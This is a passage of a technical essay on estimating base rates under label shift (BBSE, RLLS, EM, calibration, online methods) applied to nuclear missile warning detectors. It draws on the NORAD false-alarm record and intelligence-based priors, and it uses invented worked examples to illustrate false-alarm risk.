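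A stricter threshold reduces the noise. BBSE works with any fixed rule for flagging events, so the developers could use one rule for alarms and a stricter one for estimation. If the stricter rule flags 80% of attacks and only 0.01% of harmless events, the standard error for a window of 1,000 attack-free events falls to about 0.04 percentage points. But the result still depends on one event, as it does with EM. The rule flags nothing in 90% of such windows, which gives an estimate of zero, and a single flagged event gives 0.11%, at which the alarm's posterior is 50%.

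### What makes the error larger

Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that holds for any number of classes. With high probability, the squared error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × [ ‖w‖² log(n)/n + k log(m)/m ]

Here n is the number of labeled source events, m the number of events in the crisis stream, k the number of classes and w the list of true weights. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how well the detector separates the classes it is worst at telling apart. If the detector cannot separate two classes at all, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. For a perfect detector, σ equals the rarest class's share of the source data.

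The error bound also grows with the size of the shift. If attacks rise from 1% to 50% of events, their weight is 50, which magnifies any sampling error in the confusion matrix. Collecting more crisis events does not reduce this part of the error, because it comes from the source data.

The guarantee applies only if n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², which requires a lot of data when a class is rare. If attacks make up 1% of the source data, even a perfect detector has σ = 0.01, and the developers need about 13 million labeled events. If attacks and harmless events are equally common, they need about 2,500. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error may be much smaller.

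Lipton and colleagues recommend giving each class an equal share of the source data when nothing is known about the new base rates. But a warning crew knows that nearly all its events will be harmless, so the false-positive rate matters most. The developers should therefore balance the data by simulating more attacks rather than discarding harmless events.

### Pulling the estimate toward no shift

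With few source events, the measured confusion matrix can by chance be nearly non-invertible, which can make the estimate wildly wrong. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a method called RLLS. It estimates the amount of shift, θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if the base rates have not changed. It minimizes the mismatch between the two sides of the equations plus a penalty proportional to the size of θ, rather than solving the equations exactly. The penalty matters most when the data can barely distinguish a large shift from none.

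The method then scales the result down according to how much data there is:

w = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = 0 the detector's output needs no correction, and at λ = 1 the estimated shift applies in full. The resulting error bound is smaller than the BBSE bound by a factor of about k and, unlike the BBSE bound, requires no minimum number of source events.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested different values of λ on handwritten digits, using 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits were rare. The classifier was most accurate without correction when there were very few target images, with an intermediate λ when there were about 10 to 500, and with full correction when there were more than 1,000. RLLS beat BBSE throughout their experiments, but in some cases an uncorrected classifier beat both. They conclude that their results do not show how much such corrections help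 on real data, which seldom satisfy the label-shift assumption exactly.

Assuming "no shift" is a problem for a nuclear attack detector because it means keeping the source base rate, which was an engineering choice. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give a rule that sets λ to 0 until the stream reaches a length that depends on the number of source events, the largest shift the user wants to guard against, and σ. Suppose there are 100,000 source events with 1% attacks, the same invented error rates, and a largest shift of 1, which is about the size of a fall from 1% to nearly zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rule leaves the output uncorrected for about the first 25,000 events, or nearly four months. During that time, an alarm with an output of 0.90 would stay at 0.90, however low the true base rate.

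A crew could instead pull the estimate toward a base rate drawn from intelligence. The detection and false-positive rates don't depend on the mix of classes in the source data, so developers can recompute the matrix for any assumed mix and treat that mix as "no shift". RLLS would then keep the estimate near the crew's judgment until there was enough data to justify a different estimate.

### Sharing data between similar classes

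A detector that separates many types of missile has few test examples of each, so the columns of its confusion matrix are noisy. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the base rates and the confusion matrix as unknown and gives each a prior distribution. A graph links similar classes, and the prior for the base rates makes linked classes likely to have similar rates. The prior for the matrix smooths its columns, so that the detector's chances of giving similar labels are close to each other. The method gives a range of probable values for each base rate, which reflects sampling error in both the matrix and the crisis stream.

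This could help with a family of related missiles, but a space launch can look much like a missile launch and be thousands of times more common. Linking the two would pull their estimated base rates together. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks in proportion to the number of events, but a crew with a short window will have few events, so the bias may still be large. The prior distribution is also centered on equal base rates for all classes, so with two classes and almost no data it would favor an attack probability of about one half. A warning center would need to center the prior elsewhere.

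### Ranges for the weights

A crew cannot use the error bounds for BBSE and RLLS to work out how uncertain a particular estimate is, because the bounds contain constants whose values are unknown. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct ranges that do measure this uncertainty. They compute a confidence interval for every entry in the confusion matrix and for every output share, using the exact binomial distribution of the counts. They then form a region from every set of nonnegative weights that solves the equations for some combination of values inside those intervals. If all the intervals contain their true values at once with probability 1 − δ, the region contains the true weights with at least that probability, whatever the sample size and however poorly calibrated the detector.

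Li and colleagues prove that two inequalities per class describe this region exactly, apart from the requirement that weights not be negative. With upper and lower ends of the intervals marked as such, they are

upper matrix × w ≥ lower output shares

lower matrix × w ≤ upper output shares

A standard linear-programming routine finds the smallest and largest possible weight for each class. An earlier method solved the equations step by step, using intervals instead of single numbers. It could use the high end of an entry's interval in one step and the low end of the same interval in another. Its ranges were typically about 1.2 times as wide as the linear-programming ranges with two classes, and about 1,900 times as wide with 200.

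Suppose the detector in the invented example flags ten of 1,000 events. The exact 95% interval for the share flagged is 0.48% to 1.83%. If the developers knew both error rates perfectly, the base rate would lie between zero and 0.88%. The posterior probability of an attack, given an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 891, would then lie between zero and 89%. Uncertainty about the error rates would widen both ranges. The method therefore avoids false precision, but it gives the crew almost no guidance about whether the alarm is real.

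Li and colleagues also use the region to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. They tested this on news articles in 24 classes, with a target of 90%. Under extreme shifts, sets based on the BBSE estimate alone contained the true class less than 90% of the time, while sets based on the region stayed above the target. For a doubtful alarm, such a set might contain both "attack" and "harmless". When a class is rare in the source data, the largest possible weight can be very high or even unlimited, so Li and colleagues cap it at 500. They warn that high-stakes uses require thorough testing first.

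### Base rates that change from day to day

Like EM, all these methods assume the base rate is constant over the whole window, but in a crisis it may change daily. Online methods instead update the estimate as events arrive.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) repeats the BBSE calculation on each small batch of new events. The method keeps negative estimates so that positive and negative errors cancel over many batches, since replacing them with zero would create the bias described above. It then uses the estimates to retrain the classifier. It runs several versions that adapt at different speeds and combines them, so the user need not know in advance how fast the base rates will change.

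Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, adjust the existing classifier with the correction formula instead of retraining it. They estimate the base rates separately from each event. With the invented error rates, a flagged event gives an estimated attack share of 105% and a quiet one gives −1.1%. These estimates are correct on average but useless individually, so an algorithm averages them over periods when the base rates seem to change little. The algorithm chooses the periods, so users don't have to set a window length. In tests on images and text, the method often raised accuracy by 1 to 3% over earlier methods.

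Both papers measure success by dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with using an ideal classifier in each round. Over T rounds, it grows roughly as T²ᐟ³V¹ᐟ³, where V is the total change in the base rates, and no method can achieve slower growth in the worst case. The average extra loss per round grows roughly as the cube root of the average change per round, so halving it requires the base rates to change one-eighth as fast. Baby and colleagues also show that the extra loss grows as the classes become harder to separate.

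The guarantee covers the total over a long stream, so an algorithm could satisfy it over ten years and still perform badly during a nuclear crisis, which may last only a few days. The Space Force's figure works out to about 214 potential events a day, which gives a daily estimate a standard error of 0.72 percentage points. If attacks rose to 1% of events for one day, the detector would flag about four events instead of the usual two, and chance alone often produces that many.

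## Calibrating the detector before correcting it

Expectation maximization (EM) treats the detector's outputs as correct probabilities, but modern neural networks are often overconfident. Bias-corrected calibration uses labeled source events to adjust the outputs before EM runs. In a test on photographs, it cut EM's error by a factor of 36, making EM the most accurate of the main methods instead of the least. For a nuclear attack detector, however, the labeled attacks come from a simulator, so calibration can only make the outputs agree with the simulator.

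### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bell curves. Suppose each event gives one reading. Attack readings have a mean of 1, harmless readings have a mean of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The source data contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. The detector puts the probability of attack at c if the reading is positive and at 1 − c if it is negative. About 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless events have positive readings, so the detector is calibrated only if c is about 0.84.

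In a long crisis stream, EM finds the attack share that would produce the observed share of positive readings if c were correct. If the true attack share is α, the error in the estimated share is

estimated share − α = (1 − 2α)(0.84 − c)/(1 − 2c)

unless this would make the estimate negative, in which case EM returns zero. The error disappears if c is 0.84, or if attacks still make up half of all events.

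Suppose attacks make up 10% of the crisis stream. If the detector is overconfident, with c at 0.95, EM estimates 20%. An output of 0.95 implies that only 5% of harmless events have positive readings, so EM attributes the rest of the positive readings to attacks. If the detector is underconfident, with c at 0.75, EM estimates that there are no attacks.

With three or more classes, checking the probabilities for each class separately is not enough. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class detector that passes such a check but gives the wrong probabilities for particular combinations of outputs. When one class makes up 80% of the new events, EM estimates its share at 83.5%, no matter how many events there are.

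Garg and colleagues also prove a general two-term bound on EM's error. The first term comes from the limited number of crisis events and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The second is proportional to the detector's calibration error on the source data, and a longer crisis stream does not reduce it.

### Temperature, vector and bias-corrected scaling

A neural network computes a raw score zᵢ for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The simplest calibration method, temperature scaling, first divides every score by the same number T:

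p(i|x) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier aᵢ and a bias term bᵢ:

p(i|x) = exp(aᵢzᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼzⱼ + bⱼ)

Alexandari and colleagues proposed an intermediate method, bias-corrected temperature scaling, which has a single temperature but keeps the bias terms:

p(i|x) = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

In each method, developers choose the values that make the true classes most probable on labeled source events kept out of training. The logarithms of the detector's output probabilities work as well as its raw scores.

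With two classes, bias-corrected temperature scaling reduces to an older method called Platt scaling. In odds form it is

calibrated odds = eᵇ × (original odds)^(1/T)

where b is the attack bias term minus the harmless one. A temperature of 1.5 turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into 100 to 1 and leaves even odds unchanged. A bias of −2.3 divides all odds by ten.

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but not a tendency to favor one class. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues compared the average output for each class with the class's true share, and found a significantly smaller gap for the methods with bias terms. Bias terms alone may not be enough. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) uses full vector scaling on CIFAR-10 because the classifier's outputs were miscalibrated even without label shift.

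### Which source base rate to use

EM also needs the source base rates. Developers could estimate these by counting the labels or by averaging the detector's calibrated outputs over held-out source events. Alexandari and colleagues recommend averaging. They prove that, when the base rates have not changed, EM returns its starting base rates only if those equal the average outputs. The first pass of EM replaces the starting base rates with the average outputs, so if the two differ, EM estimates a shift that has not happened.

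An invented example shows how serious miscalibration can be. A detector processes 10,000 source events, of which 100 are attacks. It outputs 0.90 for 90 attacks and 10 harmless events, and about 0.001 for the other 10 attacks and 9,890 harmless events. This detector is calibrated, and its strong alarms have a likelihood ratio of 891. If a bias then multiplies all its odds by ten, the two outputs rise to 0.989 and 0.010, and the average output rises to 2%.

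| Source base rate entered | EM's estimate on the same 10,000 events | Implied likelihood ratio of a strong alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (label count) | 100% | 8,910 |
| 2% (average output) | 2% | 4,455 |

If EM uses the label count, even quiet events appear slightly more probable under attack than without one, so EM estimates that every event is an attack. Using the detector's average output instead prevents this, but a strong alarm still counts for five times as much as it should, so the detector still needs calibration.

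Alexandari and colleagues saw a similar failure on eye scans graded for diabetic retinopathy. When they used temperature scaling and estimated the pre-shift class shares from label counts, EM lowered accuracy by 64.5 percentage points. When they estimated those shares from the model's average outputs instead, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The choice made no difference for calibration methods with bias terms, because fitting those terms makes the average output for each class equal its share of the labels.

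Zhang and colleagues report the opposite for CIFAR-10. Using label counts reduced EM's error from 0.0060 to 0.0025 under extreme shift, with temperature scaling and 4,000 labeled images. Their measure may favor label counts, since it compares estimated ratios of new to old base rates with true ratios that also use the labels. In both papers, the choice of whether to use label counts hardly matters after full bias correction, which is a good reason to include the bias terms.

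Averaging the outputs also makes it possible to apply EM to a model whose training data are unknown. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for any list of options. EM reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration with labeled data reduced the error much more. Iqbal and colleagues warn that a correct average does not make the individual probabilities correct. They also note that EM cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, so an attack detector should never output zero.

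### How much calibration helps

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM, BBSE and RLLS in 2020. For CIFAR-10 they trained ten networks and ran ten trials with each, using equal numbers of labeled images and shifted test images. For the eye scans they ran 100 trials with one network. Each scan has one of five grades, and 73% of the source scans were healthy. The table gives the median squared error in the ratios of new to old base rates. In the "soft" versions of BBSE and RLLS, the confusion matrix records average probabilities instead of decisions.

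| Method | CIFAR-10, extreme shift, 8,000 images | CIFAR-10, mild shift, 8,000 images | Eye scans, 50% healthy, 500 labeled scans | Eye scans, 90% healthy, 500 labeled scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.00795 | 0.00060 | 0.351 | 0.090 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00058 | 0.470 | 0.081 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00047 | 0.402 | 0.023 |
| EM, vector scaling | 0.00020 | 0.00045 | 0.531 | 0.024 |
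| Soft BBSE, uncalibrated | 0.00092 | 0.00047 | 1.404 | 0.104 |
| Soft RLLS, uncalibrated | 0.00090 | 0.00047 | 0.919 | 0.036 |

Under extreme shift on CIFAR-10, uncalibrated EM had almost nine times the error of soft BBSE, while EM with bias correction had about a quarter of soft BBSE's error. Temperature scaling alone hardly helped. The methods differed little under mild shift, though soft RLLS was more accurate than EM on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 images.

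Calibration did not improve the base-rate estimates when the share of healthy scans fell to 50% and there were only 500 labeled scans. About 135 of those scans showed disease, spread over four grades, which is little data for fitting a bias term for each grade. The corrected classifier still gained 3.8 percentage points of accuracy with bias correction, compared with 2.0 without it, despite the larger error in the base rates. With 1,500 labeled scans, EM's error was about the same with and without bias correction.

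Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can lead to choosing the wrong method. It compares the detector's confidence in its most probable class with how often that class is correct. On 500 eye scans, vector scaling without bias terms did slightly better on this measure than bias-corrected temperature scaling. But when 90% of the new scans were healthy, EM's error was four times as large with vector scaling. Alexandari and colleagues found that the log probability assigned to the true classes was a better guide for choosing a method.

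### Why EM can beat the confusion matrix

Garg and colleagues explain EM's advantage over BBSE by treating the confusion matrix as a crude form of calibration. It gives every event assigned to a class the same probability, equal to the share of those events that really belong to the class. These probabilities are calibrated but less detailed than the detector's own. When Garg and colleagues ran EM on them, it did about as well as BBSE, so EM's advantage must come from the more detailed probabilities and not from how it fits the base rates.

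In a second experiment, they sorted the correct probabilities for the two-bell-curve problem into bins and replaced each with its bin's average. The error fell as they used more bins. With limited labeled data, though, more bins could make the calibration less accurate.

The method in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* also uses bins, but learns from labeled events how often each class falls into each bin. It does not need calibrated scores, but it assumes that each class's distribution of scores stays the same. The paper recommends bins that hold equal numbers of labeled events, because they cope better with systematic errors in the scores.

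This advice would work badly when attacks are rare. With 1,000 attacks among 100,000 labeled events and eight equal bins, the top bin holds 12,500 events. Even if all the attacks fall in that bin, the other 11,500 events in it are harmless, so the bin's likelihood ratio is only 8.6. The developers would need far narrower bins at the top of the scale.

### Later comparisons

Recent work mostly supports bias correction. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compared 16 methods on ten two-class datasets with four kinds of classifier. EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling had the best average rank for calibration error under label shift, narrowly ahead of EM without the scaling. The calibration step seemed to help with neural networks, which tend to be overconfident.

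Moreo also found cases where EM failed badly. With one type of classifier on a yeast dataset, EM had three times the calibration error of Platt scaling without shift correction, and bias correction made no difference. EM also became unstable when Moreo first calibrated the classifier for the new mix of classes, probably because EM adjusts for the new mix itself and so needs probabilities calibrated on the source data.

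In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labeled images, bias correction reduced EM's average error from 0.0196 to 0.0050 under extreme shift, but raised it from 0.0030 to 0.0039 under mild shift. Calibrating with so little data adds sampling error, so it is worthwhile only if the miscalibration would otherwise cause more error. A fall in the share of attacks from 1% to one in a million is an extreme shift, so an attack detector would need calibration. But these experiments are weak evidence of how well calibration would work at such low rates. Moreo, for example, drew the share of the positive class uniformly between 0 and 100%.

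### Calibration against simulated attacks

Simulating more attacks reduces the sampling error in the bias term, but any error in the simulator remains. The held-out attacks come from the same simulator as the training attacks, so the detector can appear calibrated even if real attacks would look different.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless events have an average brightness of 0 and simulated attacks an average of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, Platt scaling gives log odds of 6x − 18 for an event of brightness x. If real attacks would average 5, the correct formula is 5x − 12.5. The detector then gives an event of brightness 3 a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way, when the true ratio is about 12. For an event of brightness 8, it overstates the evidence by a factor of about 12. Changing the bias term alone cannot correct both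 errors. Even with the correct slope, an error of 2.3 in the bias term does as much damage as a tenfold error in the base rate.

Developers can observe real harmless events, so they can check how often these produce data like those of an alarm. This tests the denominator of the likelihood ratio but not the numerator, which comes from the simulator. The ratio should average 1 among harmless events, but checking this can't reveal a bad simulator, because a ratio calculated from any simulated signature passes, whether or not the signature is right.

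Even the denominator is hard to check for strong alarms, because harmless events rarely produce them. The ratios of harmless events average 1, so at most one in 891 can have a ratio of 891 or more. An archive of 99,000 harmless events should therefore contain at most about 111 such events, and far fewer if the detector is good. Raising a base rate of one in a million to even odds takes a ratio of about a million. At 6,500 potential events a month, a harmless event should reach that ratio no more than once every 13 years on average. The developers would have to extrapolate from weaker alarms, and the calibration formula would determine the result.

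Calibration on the source data also provides no protection if the signatures change. In the example with two bell curves, suppose the detector is perfectly calibrated and the crisis contains no attacks, but new harmless activity raises the share of harmless events with positive readings from 16% to 25%. EM then estimates that 13% of events are attacks.

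## What the methods can estimate when no attack has occurred

EM and BBSE estimate what share of the events in a stream are attacks. A warning crew needs the probability that an attack will begin in the next hour. In an epidemic the two rise together, because a higher risk of disease soon brings more sick patients to the clinic. In a nuclear crisis, the probability of attack can rise a hundredfold while the share of attacks stays at zero until an attack starts, so the crew must get that probability from outside the stream. The crew can still use the stream to estimate how common each kind of harmless event has become, which also affects the posterior.

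### Attack share and attack probability

Let h be the probability that an attack begins in the next hour, and r the number of harmless events per hour. If an attack would appear as a single event, the odds that an event with sensor data x is an attack are approximately

posterior odds = [h × p(x|attack)] / [r × p(x|harmless)]

The prior odds that an event is an attack are h/r, where h is the rate at which attacks produce such data and r is the rate at which harmless events do. The crew can measure r by counting harmless events, but they can't get h that way.

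At the Space Force's rate, r is about nine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is one in 100,000 in peacetime. After an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 891, the posterior probability of attack is 0.1%. If a crisis raises h to one in 1,000, the same alarm gives a posterior probability of 9%.

The stream shows almost no sign of this change. Even at the crisis rate, 85% of weeks would pass without an attack. Such a week is only 1.2 times as probable at the peacetime rate as at the crisis rate, so it is weak evidence for the peacetime rate.

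Once an attack starts, its share of the stream is no longer zero. If it appears as one alarm among quiet events, EM's estimate of that share depends mainly on the window length, as shown earlier. If 200 missiles appear within a few minutes, attacks make up about 96% of the last hour's events. EM would easily detect that change, but the crew would already have seen the missiles on its displays.

### The alarm record from 1977 to 1983

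The best public figures on US missile alarms are NORAD's yearly counts of two kinds of conference call. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy officer's thesis, reproduces them. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts discuss data that might indicate a threat. If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference follows, which brings in senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts precautions to help US forces survive an attack.

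| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Upper bound on attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 | 4.2% |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 3.8% |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 | 1.4% |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 | 1.2% |

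The last column uses the display conferences on possible threats, none of which concerned a real attack, to calculate an upper limit on q, the probability that such an event is an attack. The probability of seeing no attacks in n independent events is (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives the largest q that is still reasonably consistent with the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For the 255 conferences of 1983, the limit is about 1.2%.

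This bound is very loose. If a detector had given one of those events a likelihood ratio of 891, the posterior probability of attack could have been anywhere from zero to 91%. Pooling all 999 conferences from the seven years lowers the bound on the attack share to 0.3%, but the posterior for the same likelihood ratio could still be as high as 73%.

The upper bound on the attack share also fell for reasons unrelated to the risk of war. It dropped by more than 80% between 1977 and 1983 because the number of conferences grew, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Yet 1983 was a dangerous year. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists late 1983 among the periods when Soviet forces were on heightened alert.

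Counting time instead of events avoids this problem but leaves very little data. Seven years without an attack rule out only an annual probability of attack above about 35%. The record for crises is even shorter. Barrett and colleagues treat the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert, as the main case of its kind. By the same calculation, those 30 days rule out only a daily probability of attack above 9.5%.

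The threat assessment conferences had very different causes. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, explain the four of 1979 and 1980:

- In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine.
- In November 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's computer, and the displays showed a mass attack.
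- In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual threat area.
- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip inserted false missile counts into messages to the command posts.

Marsh writes that the sensor sites showed no sign of a launch in any of the threat assessment conferences. This conflicts with Hart and Goldwater's account of the October radar detection and the March launches. According to a White House memo on the March case, in the National Security Archive's collection, the projected impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

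The November incident would have been especially hard for a detector trained on simulated attacks, because the incident's simulated data would probably have matched the detector's attack signature very closely. EM would then have estimated a high share of attacks, and a test of the data's fit to the known signatures might not have revealed a problem.

### Tracking the harmless events

EM and BBSE are much better suited to common classes, which for a detector could include test launches, conventional missile fire, space launches, ground fires and false tracks. Suppose conventional missiles rise from 2% to 10% of events during a regional war, and the detector correctly identifies 95% of them and mislabels 1% of other events as conventional missiles. At 214 events a day, BBSE's estimate would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points after one day and 0.8 after a week, so one day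 would usually be enough to detect the rise.

Some of these classes already have official definitions. The 2011 instruction that Hayes summarizes sorts domestic and cooperative launches by how likely the sensors are to detect them and whether they could become reportable events. Test launches were common in the Cold War record. In June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that there were some 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were not heading in a threatening direction (Brown, 1980, *False Missile Alerts*).

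The probability of attack also depends on the mix of harmless events, as in the earlier three-class example. A crew can take the attack base rate from a source other than EM and use EM to estimate only the base rates of the harmless classes. In each pass, EM averages the reweighted probabilities for those classes as usual, then scales the averages to sum to one minus the attack base rate.

With an attack base rate of one in 10,000 taken from an outside source, the event in that example has a corrected probability of attack of 30% if harmless launches make up 1% of the stream, and 7.6% if they make up 10%.

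If the attack base rate is taken from outside and fixed near zero, EM will assign most of a real salvo to the harmless class that most resembles it, perhaps test launches. The crew would therefore need to check any sudden rise in that class against announced launches and other information before treating it as harmless.

### Supplying the attack probability from outside

A probability of attack based on intelligence is a degree of belief, not a frequency. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck use this definition in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), which treats sensor warnings as signals that can miss an attack or report one falsely. Because the evidence behind the probabilities may be thin, they ask how to represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves without breaking the rules of probability, and whether that uncertainty should affect a decision with such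 high stakes.

Such uncertainty can matter even when it leaves the current posterior unchanged. Suppose an adversary is preparing an attack, and an analyst thinks the daily chance that it begins is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, and the posterior after a single alarm on the first day depends only on this average. But ten days without an attack are more probable if the daily chance is 1%, so they lower the average to 3.4%, whereas an analyst who was certain of 5% at the start would still estimate 5%.

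*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a model that estimates the probability that a crisis will first reach the attack stage in each future period, which is the kind of number a warning crew needs. The analyst first assigns probabilities to the adversary's intentions and capabilities, which determine how quickly the crisis is likely to move from one stage to the next. Intelligence signals then update the probability of each stage, and the model calculates its estimates from these inputs.

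A simplified version with invented numbers has two stages before an attack. The analyst assigns a 20% probability to the adversary preparing to attack, with a 5% chance of an attack each day if it is preparing and none otherwise. The chance of an attack in the next day is then 1%. At 214 events a day, this is a base rate of about one in 21,400, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 891 has a 4% posterior probability of being a real attack. If a signal that is three times as probable when the adversary is preparing as when it is not arrives before the alarm, the probability of preparation rises to 43%, the daily chance of attack to 2.1% and the alarm's posterior probability to 8%.

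The signal could also be an absence of activity. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted. Silence is evidence of an attack if it is more probable when a fleet is sailing to attack than when it is not. An infrared satellite would not have detected this silence, which is a good argument for using outside information.

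Other models are less suitable for judging an alarm. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, combines 14 scenarios to calculate the total probability of nuclear war. This total includes wars that begin with a false alarm, so a crew deciding whether an alarm is false could not simply use it as the base rate. Barrett and colleagues' main paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), takes the probability of a crisis as a separate input and uses the NORAD counts only for the rate of false alarms, which those counts can help to estimate.

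### Strategic intelligence as a third sensor

The US apparently once combined intelligence and sensor data by a simpler rule. Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) reports that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to strategic intelligence, infrared satellites and ground radars. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. Blair warned that in a period of tension, one false alarm from a sensor could therefore have convinced NORAD of an attack.

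Blair's book draws on discussions with many US and Russian experts, so it is not an official statement of procedure. Marsh describes a stricter rule that required two different families of sensors for high confidence, but her analysis assumes peacetime. Both accounts may be right for different conditions.

Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, which shows why it is a mistake to weight intelligence and the sensors equally. In the earlier two-sensor example, the infrared and radar data together raised a base rate of one in a million to a posterior of 47%. If the radar has not yet had a chance to see the missile, but intelligence has raised the base rate a hundredfold, the infrared data give a posterior of only 8%. The two-out-of-three rule would give high confidence in both cases. Intelligence would have to raise the base rate a thousandfold to have the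 same effect as the radar data.

A radar detection concerns one object, and if that object turns out to be harmless, the detection has no bearing on the next alarm. But an intelligence warning applies to every alarm in the crisis, so under the voting rule the same warning would support one false alarm after another.

Marsh puts the rate of serious false alarms at about one a year, and calculates that two independent ones would overlap long enough to trigger a response to a supposed attack by intercontinental missiles less than once in 19,000 years. If intelligence already counts as one positive indication, a single false alarm is enough, and a 30-day crisis would have about an 8% chance of containing one. This may be too high, because some of the alarms she counted came from computer faults and not from sensors. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, use NORAD's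 data to estimate a much higher chance, about 50%, of a sufficiently severe false alarm in a lengthy crisis if the country would launch on warning.

### Counting the same alarm twice

An outside estimate works as the base rate in the correction formula only if it leaves out the alarm that the crew is judging. In the example above, the base rate was one in 21,400 and the alarm raised the probability of attack to 4%. Suppose intelligence staff hear about the alarm, do this calculation themselves and report 4%. If the crew enters that figure as the base rate and applies the likelihood ratio of 891 again, the posterior becomes 97%. The alarm has been counted twice, as it is when EM is run on a single alarm, but here each office counts it once, and neither may notice the error.

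Less obvious forms of double counting arise when evidence overlaps only in part. For an alarm followed by an intelligence report, the correct calculation is

posterior odds = prior odds × [p(alarm|attack) / p(alarm|harmless)] × [p(report|alarm, attack) / p(report|alarm, harmless)]

The last factor measures how much the report adds once the alarm is known. If the report only repeats the alarm, the factor is 1 and the crew's estimate should not change. If it comes from an independent source, the crew can multiply by its full likelihood ratio. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model allows for cases in between by including each source's reliability, so several signals from one unreliable source do not count as several independent confirmations.

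In 1980, the command posts had overlapping evidence of this kind. Hart and Goldwater explain that satellites and some radars sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four posts, while NORAD analyzed the same data and sent its results to the other three. An officer at one of those three posts therefore had two displays based on the same sensors. Agreement between them was evidence against a computer or communication fault, but not against a sensor error. When the chip failed that June, the direct display showed no missiles, which helped officers recognize the error. Afterwards, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two displays under most conditions before alerting the bomber force.

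An alarm can also distort the outside estimate after the alarm has ended. In the two-stage example, the alarm raises the probability that the adversary is preparing to attack from 20% to 23%. If the crew then establishes that the alarm was false, the probability should return almost exactly to 20%. An analyst who has recorded only the new figure may leave it at 23%, and the staff will then assess the next alarm using a base rate that is too high. To prevent this, the staff would have to keep the estimate from before the alarm and a list of the evidence behind it.

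## How the signature of an attack changes when the adversary's options change

Correcting a detector's output requires a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The base rate of attack has to come from outside the detector's data stream, and so does part of the likelihood ratio, because "attack" covers several kinds of event and the adversary chooses among them. In a crisis, an adversary may turn to options it would not have used in peacetime. The signature of "attack" then changes even if every missile looks the same as before, so the label-shift assumption fails. Developers can fix this by treating each type of attack as a separate class, provided they have examples of every type. This fix does not work for a new weapon or for an attack on the sensors themselves.

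### A mixture of attack types

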